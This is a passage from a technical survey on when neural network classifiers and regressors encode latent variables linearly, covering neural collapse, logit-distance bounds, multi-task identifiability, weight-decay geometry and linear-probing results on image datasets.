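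The coarse labels don't depend on the difference between an airplane and a dog, so in Zhou and Klindt's theorem this difference belongs to the remainder $\nu(z)$, which doesn't affect the loss. The network still learned this difference early in training, when its representations clustered by original class. The merged labels drew the pairs together only later. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu split each class at random into two, the representations formed ten clusters before twenty, and the ten-class grouping remained faintly visible at the end.

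This structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, another convolutional architecture. Its strength depended on the learning rate, the weight decay and how much the merged classes differed. With the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, which put similar classes together, the network mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, though it separated buses, pickup trucks and trains from bicycles. When the same classes were grouped at random, those within each group separated much better.

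The experiment is good evidence that collapse is incomplete in practice, but weaker evidence about linear encoding. It recovered discrete classes, and finding two separate clusters doesn't show whether a continuous variable such as position varies along a straight line within them. The surviving variation was also small, which a high forward $R^2$ would not reveal.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on four Gaussian clusters that share two labels. After a certain number of gradient steps, representations from the same cluster are much closer together than those from different clusters with the same label. The proof doesn't cover what happens if training continues indefinitely.

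Theorists have generally not followed this route. The unconstrained features model, which Massion and colleagues describe as arguably still the most common theoretical approach to neural collapse, leaves out the input structure that survived in the CIFAR-10 networks. Researchers also disagree about how far collapse extends beyond the training set. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu cite one study that found it only on training pictures and another that found it on test pictures and new classes. This matters for probing because experimenters usually score probes on pictures the network hasn't seen.

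### Nearly equal predictions, different representations

If the labels are uncertain enough for a minimum to exist but training stops slightly above it, the excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the network's. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that a small divergence does not guarantee a nearly linear encoder.

Their theorem compares two networks with $m$-dimensional representations. In the first, the class vectors (the rows of the head) all have length $\rho$ and point in different directions, and each picture's representation is closest in angle to one class vector. The second network is the first with its class vectors permuted and the representations moved with them, so that each representation keeps its length and its angle to its own class vector. Both networks therefore give the same class the highest probability for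 every picture, but the other classes near each representation differ, and so does the ranking of the unlikely labels. As $\rho$ grows, the probabilities of all the unlikely labels go to zero, and so does the KL divergence between the networks' outputs, while the representations don't change.

Four labels in a plane are enough to show this. In the first network, let the class vectors of A, B, C and D point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and let each picture's representation be a unit vector in the direction of its class. The second network exchanges B and C. For a picture of A, the first network's scores for the four classes are $\rho, 0, -\rho, 0$, and the second network's are $\rho, -\rho, 0, 0$. The KL divergence between them is

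$$\frac{\rho\,(1 - e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho} + 2 + e^{-\rho}},$$

and it is the same for pictures of the other classes. It falls from 0.13 at $\rho = 3$ to 0.00007 at $\rho = 12$. Over the same range, the disagreement about the log-odds of B against C grows from 6 to 24.

No linear map, even with a shift, turns one arrangement into the other. Such maps preserve midpoints, and in the first network A and C have the same midpoint as B and D. In the second network these midpoints are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$.

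The general construction needs at least $m + 2$ labels. Nielsen and colleagues give a separate construction for $m + 1$ labels, where a linear map can produce any rearrangement of the class vectors. They also simulated a pair of permuted networks and measured the mean canonical correlation between their representations. This measure pairs the most strongly correlated directions in the two representations and averages their correlations. It equals 1 if an invertible linear map relates the representations.

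| Length of class vectors, $\rho$ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence falls almost ten-thousandfold while the two representations remain practically uncorrelated.

A corollary applies this to ordinary benchmarks that give each picture exactly one label. On such a dataset, two networks can both have a cross-entropy as close to zero as we like while their representations are far from linearly related. A low training loss is therefore not enough to show that a network encodes the latents linearly. Nielsen and colleagues say that Reizinger and colleagues' theorem may need additional assumptions before it applies to networks trained in practice.

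They found a similar rearrangement in trained networks. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional representation so that they could plot it. In one run, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55.

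This pair illustrates the permutation but is weak evidence for the theorem. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. Two dimensions are also probably too few for the labels of ten classes, in which case the best encoder is generically nonlinear.

### Measures of closeness that do constrain the representation

KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so it barely registers a change from one chance in a million to one in a billion. The log-odds argument treats such a change as seriously as any other. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance between networks that uses log-probabilities without this weighting. Its main term, for a label $y$, is

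$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the two networks' probabilities, and $\psi(y)$ and $\psi'(y)$ are the standard deviations, across pictures, of each network's log-odds for $y$ against a reference label. The full distance takes the largest such term over the labels. It also includes a matching term with the roles of pictures and labels exchanged, and two terms that received almost no weight in the experiments.

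If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of the two representations is at most $2m\varepsilon$. To measure dissimilarity, each representation is converted into log-odds using its own head and standardised. The dissimilarity is then 1 minus the average covariance along the best-matched directions. In the simulation with growing class vectors, the new distance stayed at about 1.32 throughout, so it reflected the difference between the representations where KL divergence did not.

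The bound is informative only if $2m\varepsilon$ is below 1. For two dimensions, this requires a distance below 0.25, whereas the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. For 768 dimensions, it requires a distance below about 0.00065.

Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks on points in a plane, with labels that depended on the angle, and varied the width of the layers from 16 to 256 neurons. They used twenty random seeds per width and kept only the networks with over 90% accuracy. As width increased, this distance between networks and the dissimilarity of their representations both fell on average and varied less from pair to pair. The evidence for this distance comes only from synthetic data.

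A follow-up gives a simpler measure. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, take the root mean squared difference $d$ between two networks' class scores, after centring the scores for each picture. If both networks give every class a probability of at least $\tau$ on every picture, with $\tau$ below 1/3, then

$$d^2 \le \frac{4 (\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \text{mean canonical correlation} \ge 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

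where $\mu_m$ is the $m$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance of one network's scores. A small divergence does constrain the representation, then, as long as no label becomes too unlikely.

We can apply these bounds to the three classes on a circle by treating the data generating process as one of the two networks. At $\kappa = 2$, every class probability is at least 0.024, and $m\mu_m$ is 6. If a trained network's class probabilities are also at least 0.024 and its expected loss is 0.001 nats above the minimum, its mean canonical correlation with the true latents is at least 0.62. If the excess loss is 0.0001 nats, this lower bound rises to 0.96. At $\kappa = 10$, however, the smallest class probability is about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the excess loss is below about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ nats.

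Trained networks can do much better than this worst case. In synthetic tests by Reizinger and colleagues, for example, a linear probe recovered five latents almost perfectly at $\kappa = 10$. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something besides the loss, such as the dynamics of early training, may explain this success.

They also tested whether matching probabilities preserves linearly decodable attributes. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Their teacher learned to predict both the class of a bird in a synthetic picture, out of 33 classes, and attributes such as crest colour from the same ten-dimensional representation. The students learned only from the teacher's class outputs. Some minimised KL divergence, and others minimised the differences between class scores. The table gives averages over 25 students of each kind. Random guessing would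 get an attribute right about 3% of the time.

| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute score differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared score differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

All the students classified birds as well as the teacher, but those trained on KL divergence lost nearly all the attribute information. The teacher's 33 scores are a linear function of its ten-dimensional representation, so a student that reproduces every score, including those of very unlikely classes, also reproduces that representation up to a linear map.

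However, some of the gap may reflect slower training in the students trained to minimise KL divergence. On this dataset they ended with a higher KL divergence than the students trained on score differences, so they had stopped well short of their optimum. Matching every score also has a drawback, because a teacher's scores for very unlikely classes may be mostly noise.

### Agreement between networks and agreement with the truth

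Most of these results compare trained networks with each other, whereas the original question concerns the latents. Nelson and colleagues give approximate definitions of both kinds of agreement. A representation is statistically near-identifiable if, for any two networks that minimise the loss, some simple transformation $t$ (such as a linear map) brings one encoder within $\varepsilon$ of the other:

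$$\lVert f - t \circ f' \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

It is structurally near-identifiable if, for every minimising network, some such transformation brings the encoder within $\varepsilon$ of the true latents.

If two encoders are both close to invertible linear functions of the latents, they are also close to linear functions of each other. The converse is false, and neural collapse is a counterexample. Wang and Palmer (2023), in *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning*, trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks with a loss that pulls together images with the same label. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the canonical correlations between the two networks rose as the variation within classes shrank. This makes sense because full collapse leaves each network with $K$ equally spaced points, and a linear map can take any such set of points to any other. The two networks'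 representations would then be exact linear functions of each other, even though neither retained any information about position or size within a class.

Disagreement between networks is more informative than agreement. If two networks with as many dimensions as there are latents both encoded those latents linearly and without loss, a linear map would relate their representations. When no such map exists, at least one network must encode the latents nonlinearly or lose some of them. The permuted networks are therefore a problem for the claim about latents as well as the claim about agreement.

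Nelson and colleagues measured how closely the representations of two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on the same data agreed. After the best linear map, the average mismatch was 17.5% of the diameter of the representation space, compared with 20.6% after the best combination of rotation, reflection, shift and overall scaling. A mismatch of this size is considerable because the diameter is the largest distance between any two points.

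Their definitions also don't cover imperfect training. They allow an error of $\varepsilon$ in the representation, but still compare networks that exactly minimise the loss. If the labels are certain and nothing penalises large weights, no network exactly minimises cross-entropy.

A guarantee about the true latents that tolerates imperfect training does exist for a different kind of loss. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) analyses a self-supervised method that trains a network to give similar representations to two related observations while keeping the covariance of the representation close to the identity matrix. Suppose the latents are Gaussian, with correlation $\gamma$ between the two observations. If the similarity loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$ and the covariance is off by at most $\varepsilon$, then some rotation or reflection $Q$ satisfies

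$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z) - Qz \rVert^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\gamma(1 - \gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a perfect covariance, the error is at most about 0.059, for latents that each have variance 1. A linear function of the latents has correlation $\gamma$ between the two observations, but a purely nonlinear one has a correlation of at most $\gamma^2$. Each unit of the encoder's variance that comes from nonlinear functions therefore adds at least $2\gamma(1-\gamma)$ to the loss, so the error shrinks steadily as the excess loss falls. Under cross-entropy, the loss added by a nonlinear component can become arbitrarily small as labels grow more certain, because the component may change only probabilities that are already close to zero.

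## What do several tasks or numerical targets add?

Squared error on numerical targets avoids the trouble that nearly certain labels cause for cross-entropy, and it shortens the argument for a linear encoder.

Suppose a network predicts $t$ numbers from each picture. The true targets are $y = L^* z + \varepsilon$, where row $i$ of $L^*$ holds the weights of task $i$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero for every $z$. (Centring the latents and the targets removes any constants.) The network predicts $U h(z)$, and its expected squared error splits into two parts:

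$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - U h(z) \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert L^* z - U h(z) \rVert^2.$$

No network can reduce the first part. The second part is zero only if

$$U h(z) = L^* z,$$

which does the same job here as the log-odds equation does for classifiers.

Suppose that $L^*$ has rank $n$ and that the representation has $m = n$ dimensions. Then some $n$ tasks have linearly independent weights, and keeping only their rows gives $D\,h(z) = B z$ with $B$ invertible. As in the proof for classifiers, $D$ must also be invertible, so $h(z) = D^{-1} B z$. This requires at least $n$ independent tasks, whereas a classifier needs $n + 1$ classes because its log-odds are taken relative to one of them.

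For example, let $z_1$ be position and $z_2$ size, and let the targets be $2z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. If the head is the identity matrix, the representation $(h_1, h_2)$ consists of the two targets. Position is then $(h_1 + h_2)/3$ and size is $(h_1 - 2h_2)/3$. A third target of $3z_1$ would add no information, because it is the sum of the other two.

The squared error has a finite minimum even when the targets are exact. Imperfect training also does less harm. If the loss is $\delta$ above its minimum, some linear readout of the representation recovers the latents with a total mean squared error of at most $\delta / \sigma_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $L^*$. It measures how strongly the tasks depend on the latent direction that affects them least. In the example, each latent has variance 1 and $\sigma_{\min}^2$ is about 1.7, so an excess loss of 0.01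 limits the error to 0.006. Nielsen and colleagues' bound for classifiers requires a far smaller excess loss when labels are nearly certain.

Near-duplicate tasks weaken the guarantee. The targets $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 1.01 z_2$ are linearly independent, but $\sigma_{\min}^2$ is only about 0.000025. The same excess loss then allows an error of 400, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

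Two limits from classification also apply here. The encoder is linear in whatever coordinates make the targets linear, so a network that predicts an object's area will encode area linearly, but not width. If $m$ is larger than the rank of $L^*$, the representation can also contain a remainder $\nu(z)$ that does not affect the head's output.

### Counting independent tasks

*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) proves the regression result by first comparing two networks. If both give the same predictions on every task, their representations span all $n$ dimensions, and one of them has $n$ tasks with independent weights, then an invertible matrix relates the two representations. Replacing one network with the true data generating process gives the same relation between the other network's representation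 and the true latents.

In their model, a latent may be a cause of the target in one task and an effect of it in another. After training, they use these changing roles to search for the matrix that mixes the latents in the learned representation. If the roles vary enough between tasks, this second stage recovers each latent separately, up to order and scale. Ordinary training on the targets doesn't separate the latents by itself.

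They tested both stages on synthetic data with 20 latents and 500 tasks. A random neural network turned the latents into 50 to 200 observed numbers. The first-stage representation had an average correlation of 84% to 98% with the true latents after the best linear alignment, depending on the setting. The second stage matched individual latents about equally well.

For real data, Chen and colleagues used 21,263 superconducting materials and 80 targets, such as mean atomic mass and thermal conductivity, which the network had to predict from the chemical formula. Nobody knows the true latents in these data, so they trained each model five times and measured how well the runs agreed.

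| Dimensions of the representation | Agreement after linear alignment | Agreement on individual latents after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 93.2% | 84.6% |
| 40 | 78.6% | 46.3% |
| 80 | 52.0% | 48.9% |

They infer that the 80 targets amount to only 10 to 20 independent tasks. This fits the theory, since 15 independent tasks would leave 25 of the 40 dimensions free to differ between runs. Larger models may also just be harder to train consistently, and agreement between runs doesn't show that any of them found the true latents. Still, the result is a good reason to count independent tasks rather than targets when applying the theorem.

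### Fewer tasks than latents

With fewer than $n$ independent tasks, the targets determine only some combinations of the latents, and recovering more requires other assumptions. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the latents are statistically independent and requires the coordinates of the learned representation to be independent too.

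When there are as many tasks as latents, this requirement improves the result from "up to a linear map" to "up to order and scale", if the latents aren't Gaussian. (Rotating a set of independent Gaussian variables with equal variance leaves them independent, so independence isn't enough to identify the original ones.) The theorem covers both numerical targets and sets of yes-or-no labels whose log-odds are linear in the latents.

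Ahuja and colleagues also prove that a single task can be enough under severe assumptions. The latents, rescaled by their task weights, must all have the same distribution, and its log-density must be a polynomial whose degree grows at least in proportion to the number of latents. The encoder must come from a restricted family of smooth invertible functions. Under these conditions, the map from true to learned latents has to preserve many norms at once. For example, in two dimensions, the only invertible maps that preserve both $|u_1| + |u_2|$ and $u_1^2 + u_2^2$ are swaps and sign changes. More latents require more such constraints, so the degree has to grow.

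Training a network under an exact independence constraint is difficult, so Ahuja and colleagues approximated it by training a network normally and then applying linear independent component analysis to its representation. They tried 16, 24 and 50 latents, with the number of tasks ranging from half the number of latents to the same number. For numerical targets, the transformed representation matched individual latents much better than the raw one did, even with half as many tasks as latents. For yes-or-no labels, the gains were smaller and disappeared with 50 latents, which they attribute to the classifiers' failure to reach the best possible predictions. The experiments don't test the single-task theorem, because it assumes continuous latents and these took only the values 0 and 1.

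### Yes-or-no tasks with noisy evidence

A completely certain yes-or-no answer reveals only which side of a boundary the latents are on. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) shows that noise in the observations can make yes-or-no answers almost as informative as numerical targets.

Each trial of the experiment used a point $z$ drawn at random from a square (or a higher-dimensional cube) with sides of length 1. A fixed random neural network scrambled 20 noisy copies of the point. The scrambled copies then went into a recurrent network, which updates its activations as each new input arrives. For each of several straight lines, the recurrent network had to report which side the original point was on.

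After $T$ observations with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate of $z$ is the average $\mu$ of the unscrambled copies, with an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$ in each coordinate. Let line $i$ consist of the points where $c_i \cdot z = b_i$, with $c_i$ of length 1. Ignoring the edges of the square, the probability that $z$ is on the positive side is

$$p_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\,(c_i \cdot \mu - b_i)\right),$$

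where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A network that outputs the correct probabilities therefore also specifies the distance from $\mu$ to every line. If the vectors $c_i$ span the latent space, which takes at least $n$ tasks, these distances determine $\mu$.

This argument shows that the outputs determine $\mu$, but not that the representation encodes it linearly. To show linearity, Vafidis and colleagues use the fact that $\Phi$ resembles the sigmoid function that turns each of the network's weighted sums into a probability. If $a_i$ is the weighted sum for task $i$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_i) \approx 0.59\,a_i$, so $\mu$ is approximately a linear function of the representation.

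The approximation is good only near the lines. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $T = 20$, a point 0.05 from a line has a 0.87 probability of being on the correct side, and the approximation is accurate to about 1%. At a distance of 0.3, the true log-odds are about 25, but the linear approximation gives 11. An optimal network would therefore be nonlinear far from the lines, but the difference barely affects the loss because both values imply near-certainty.

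Vafidis and colleagues fitted linear probes for the two coordinates of $z$ and found a median $R^2$ of 0.97 across five networks. This is close to the limit, since a perfect average of 20 observations with $\sigma = 0.2$ would give an $R^2$ of about 0.976. Probes fitted on three quadrants of the square and tested on the fourth had a median $R^2$ of 0.96. The second result is better evidence of a consistent linear code, because probes would not transfer to the fourth quadrant if the quadrants were arranged as a tetrahedron.

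Both scores rose with the number of tasks, and the gap between them narrowed. When the experimenters increased the number of latents, transfer was poor with fewer tasks than latents and improved once there were at least as many. In recurrent networks, the improvement was abrupt with few latents and gradual with many. Transformers transferred almost perfectly as soon as the number of tasks reached the number of latents. At that point, their directions for different latents were also nearly at right angles, and remained so with more tasks. Recurrent networks needed many more tasks than latents to reach nearly right angles.

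In these experiments, networks encoded the latents better when noise made the labels harder to predict and less certain, as the theory predicts. Recurrent networks trained on two latents developed a two-dimensional sheet of stable states only when they trained with noise. Each position on the sheet stored an estimate of the two latents. More noise during training improved transfer further, even though accuracy on the training tasks fell to the low 90s. With enough noise, networks trained on three tasks transferred as well as networks trained on twelve tasks with less noise.

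### When the targets are the latents themselves

Good transfer raises the question of why training would prefer the square to the tetrahedron, when a linear head can read both latents from either one. Wang and colleagues prove that weight decay is enough to produce the square in a simple setting. Their theorem, in a version revised in March 2026, makes these assumptions:

- There are $n$ binary latents with values $+1$ and $-1$, and every combination of values is equally common in the training data.
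- The targets are the latents themselves.
- The network has one hidden layer of at least $2n$ ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.
- Training reaches the global minimum of the squared error plus a small penalty on the squares of all weights and biases.
- The inputs are either whitened, meaning that different inputs are uncorrelated, or "target-aligned", meaning that the input variation that follows the latents is at least as strong as any variation unrelated to them.

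At every global minimum, the dot product of two inputs' representations is then $2b$ times the number of latents on which the inputs agree, where $b$ is a constant. For size and position, the dot product is $4b$ for two pictures that agree on both latents, $2b$ for two that agree on one, and 0 for two that agree on neither. The squared distance is therefore $4b$ between kinds that agree on one latent and $8b$ between kinds that agree on neither, so the four kinds lie at the corners of a square. With more latents, the representations form a hypercube, and the parallelism score is 1.

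The proof replaces the network's weights with a description of what each hidden neuron does. Let $a_k$ list the total input that neuron $k$ receives on each training example. For given hidden activity, the best output weights have an exact formula, and substituting it leaves

$$E = \lambda_1 \sum_k a_k^\top K_X^{+} a_k + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{tr}\Big[\Big(\lambda_2 I + \sum_k \phi(a_k)\phi(a_k)^\top\Big)^{-1} K_Y\Big].$$

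Here $\phi$ is the ReLU function, $K_X$ and $K_Y$ contain the dot products between inputs and between targets, $K_X^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $K_X$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the strengths of the penalties on the two layers. The first term is the penalty on the first-layer weights that produce the neurons' activity from the inputs. The second is the remaining prediction error plus the penalty on the output weights.

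The neurons enter this formula only through sums, so their order doesn't matter and we can describe the layer by how many neurons have each pattern of activity. Wang and colleagues allow this distribution to be continuous, as if the layer were infinitely wide. The loss is a convex function of the distribution, so any distribution that satisfies the conditions for a minimum is a global minimum. These conditions define what physicists call a mean-field problem, in which each neuron minimises its own energy and that energy depends on the other neurons only through their combined activity.

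For the permitted inputs, each neuron in the solution responds to one value of one latent, such as "large", and outputs zero otherwise. There are only $2n$ types of these neurons, so a network with $2n$ neurons can reach the minimum of the infinitely wide problem.

This result is stronger than decodability. The tetrahedron can also give zero prediction error, but a third of its variance comes from the product of size and position, which neither target needs. The theorem shows that the optimum under weight decay has no such component. The geometry also depends on the format of the labels. With two separate binary targets, weight decay produces a square with a parallelism of 1, whereas complete neural collapse produces a tetrahedron with a parallelism of 0 if the same four kinds of picture are labelled as four separate classes.

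Wang and colleagues extend the result to other activation functions in wide networks. With odd functions such as tanh, individual neurons generally respond to several latents, but the layer as a whole still has parallel directions. For deeper networks they prove only that the parallel solution is a local minimum, so better solutions might exist.

The theorem's assumptions about the inputs are a more serious limitation for image classifiers. They exclude images, where lighting and background can change pixels more than the labelled variables do. The network also receives the latents as its targets, so the theorem describes the geometry of known variables and doesn't show that a network can discover hidden ones. Because the latents are binary, the theorem doesn't show whether a continuous variable would follow a straight line.

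### Neural collapse with continuous targets

In Wang and colleagues' solution, all inputs with the same target values have identical representations. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) found a related effect with continuous targets, which they call neural regression collapse. They trained networks on six datasets, each with one to three targets, for tasks such as controlling simulated robots, predicting a driver's speed and steering, and estimating people's ages from photographs. Late in training, the representations shrank towards a subspace with as many dimensions as there were targets, and the rows of the head lay in the same subspace.

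To explain it, they used the unconstrained features model. Let $\lambda_U$ and $\lambda_H$ be the penalties on the head and the representations, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the targets. Unless the penalties are very large, every optimum has the form

$$h_i = \sqrt{\lambda_U/\lambda_H}\; U^\top \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(y_i - \bar y).$$

The representation of example $i$ is therefore a linear function of its targets and varies continuously, unlike the representation in a fully collapsed classifier. If the targets are exactly $L^* z$, the representation is linear in those combinations of the latents and has no remainder $\nu(z)$.

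Without the penalties, the optimal solutions are

$$h_i = U^{+} y_i + (I - U^{+}U)\,\zeta_i,$$

where $U$ is any matrix of full rank and $\zeta_i$ is any vector. The second term is the remainder that the head ignores, and nothing constrains it. Experiments agreed with this prediction: there was no collapse without weight decay, but a small amount was enough to produce it. A large penalty can also remove a target. If the targets are uncorrelated and $\lambda_U \lambda_H$ exceeds the variance of one of them, the best solution ignores that target and always predicts its mean.

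Collapse can also occur before the final representation. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) measured it throughout eight-layer networks and ResNets and found that several of the layers nearest the output had collapsed. In these layers, a linear function of the activations predicted the targets about as well as the whole network did. This is evidence that ordinary training with weight decay can make variables linear in layers before the last, where the identifiability theorems don't guarantee it. The evidence applies only to variables that are themselves targets.

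Rangamani and Unal also found that the number of dimensions a collapsed layer uses depends on the number of independent targets. One of their datasets has four measurements of the same program's running time on a graphics processor, which should be nearly equal. The collapsed layers used essentially one dimension for all four. On synthetic data with ten targets that depended on two underlying dimensions, the collapsed layers used about two.

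Collapse again required weight decay. A ResNet-18 trained on driving images collapsed with a weight decay of 0.005 but not with 0.0005 or less. The networks with little weight decay also had low training and test error. Too much weight decay produced collapsed layers and worse predictions.

Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps a network on new data. Rangamani and Unal found only a small gap between training and test error in collapsed networks and concluded that collapse promotes generalisation. But a network can have a small gap and still have high error on both sets. A better test is to compare collapsed networks directly with others. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) did this on five simulated robot tasks in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* and found that the collapsed networks had higher test error.

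They explained this with intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved surface, which they estimated from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In collapsed networks, the representations typically had a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets. One task had six targets with an intrinsic dimension of about 5.3, but the representations in one collapsed network had an intrinsic dimension of 3.6 and lay on a curved surface. In two other tasks, with two and three targets, some networks compressed their representations onto a curve.

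These networks don't match the unconstrained features model. An invertible linear function of the targets would have the same intrinsic dimension as the targets, so representations with a lower intrinsic dimension must have lost information about them. A network can therefore meet the usual criterion for regression collapse without encoding its targets linearly. Networks trained with stronger weight decay tended to have lower intrinsic dimension, so the higher test error may come partly from excessive weight decay rather than from collapse itself. Dong and colleagues also observed collapse with little or no weight decay when they made the networks deeper or used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. But among networks that hadn't collapsed, lower intrinsic dimension was associated with better performance when data were scarce or noisy.

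### Latents outside the targets

A network trained with squared error alone to estimate age from photographs of faces can encode the position of the head in any way or not at all. If weight decay is added, the theory predicts that the network's representation will vary along a single line that corresponds to age. A probe for head position should then fail if head position is unrelated to age.

Real networks may keep more than this. Rangamani and Unal define a collapsed layer as one that "exclusively contains information about the target", but their measurements can't establish that. They measure how much variance lies outside the main directions, how well those directions align with the targets and the weights, and how well the layer predicts the targets. Even if only 1% of the variance lies outside the main directions, a linear probe could read head position perfectly from that 1%, provided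 that the variation is consistent.

Training on more tasks is a more reliable way to preserve a latent, because the network then has to encode the latent to predict well. An early experiment in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning* (Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues, 2021) supports this. The experiment used three image datasets with recorded latents and created ten numerical targets for each dataset by passing the latents through random neural networks. It compared encoders trained on all ten targets with encoders trained on one target and with untrained encoders.

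The encoders trained on ten targets scored higher on nearly all of four standard measures of disentanglement, which broadly assess how well a representation separates the latents. These measures don't test for linear encoding, and the linear theorem doesn't apply to this experiment because the targets were nonlinear in the latents and each task had its own multi-layer head. Maziarka and colleagues also froze the encoders and trained new networks to reconstruct the original pictures from the representations. Reconstructions from the ten-task encoders closely resembled the originals, while those from the single-task and untrained encoders were very poor.

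## What do linear probes find in trained image classifiers?

A classifier's labels usually describe only part of the scene, and the cross-entropy loss does not determine what the network encodes about the rest. Using linear probes, researchers have found that networks trained only to name an object often also encode its position, its size and the camera's angle. The identifiability theorem does not fully explain these findings.

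### How a probing study works

Experimenters need images whose latent variables are known, usually because a program generated the images or a machine arranged the scene. They also need other probe scores for comparison, because training is only one possible cause of a high score.

The simplest comparison is to run the same probe on raw pixels. Average brightness, for instance, is a weighted sum of pixels, so a linear probe can decode it without the network. The experimenter should also probe the same network before training. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulations, latent variables were almost perfectly decodable from wide enough networks with random weights, so only the difference between the trained and untrained scores reflects training.

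Another check is to shuffle the recorded values among the pictures and refit the probe. A probe on a 512-dimensional representation has 513 parameters and can usually match any values on 500 pictures. The refitted probe's score on new pictures shows what chance produces, including any gain from trying several layers and reporting the best one. The probing literature that Sevetlidis reviews also uses selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on the real variable with its accuracy on arbitrary labels.

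More powerful probes make the results harder to interpret. If every setting of the latents gives a different image, a flexible enough nonlinear probe could recover all the latents from the pixels, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success. Restricting the probe to weighted sums reduces this problem, although a linear probe also becomes more powerful as the representation gets wider.

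Even a well-controlled probe score shows only that the information is present. A shape classifier may encode position even though its classification head doesn't use it. Testing whether the network uses position requires intervening on the activations.

### Reading position from a shape classifier

Reizinger and colleagues probed networks on DisLib, a benchmark of image datasets with recorded latents. They trained a three-layer network without convolutions and a ResNet18, both with 512-dimensional representations, to predict only the object's category, which in dSprites is square, ellipse or heart. They then fitted linear decoders for the other variables and reported the correlation between true and predicted values, averaged over three training runs. They left out periodic variables such as full rotation, which a network can't encode continuously along a line.

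| Dataset | Variable | Pixels | Three-layer network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | scale | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| dSprites | horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| dSprites | vertical position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D | object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D | azimuth | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| MPI 3D | horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| MPI 3D | vertical position | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
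| MPI 3D real | horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| MPI 3D real | vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Cars 3D | elevation | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| smallNORB | elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The linear decoder predicts every variable better from either network's representations than from pixels. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variance that the decoder explains. For horizontal position in dSprites, that share rises from 85% with pixels to 98% with the ResNet18. For vertical position in the photographs of MPI 3D real, it rises from 19% to only 50%.

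Azimuth in Shapes 3D is an angle, but it never wraps around because it takes only 15 values between −30 and 30 degrees (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*). The near-zero score from pixels probably comes from the random colours of the floor, wall and object. Turning the view brightens a given pixel in some scenes and darkens it in others, so no fixed weighting of pixels tracks the angle.

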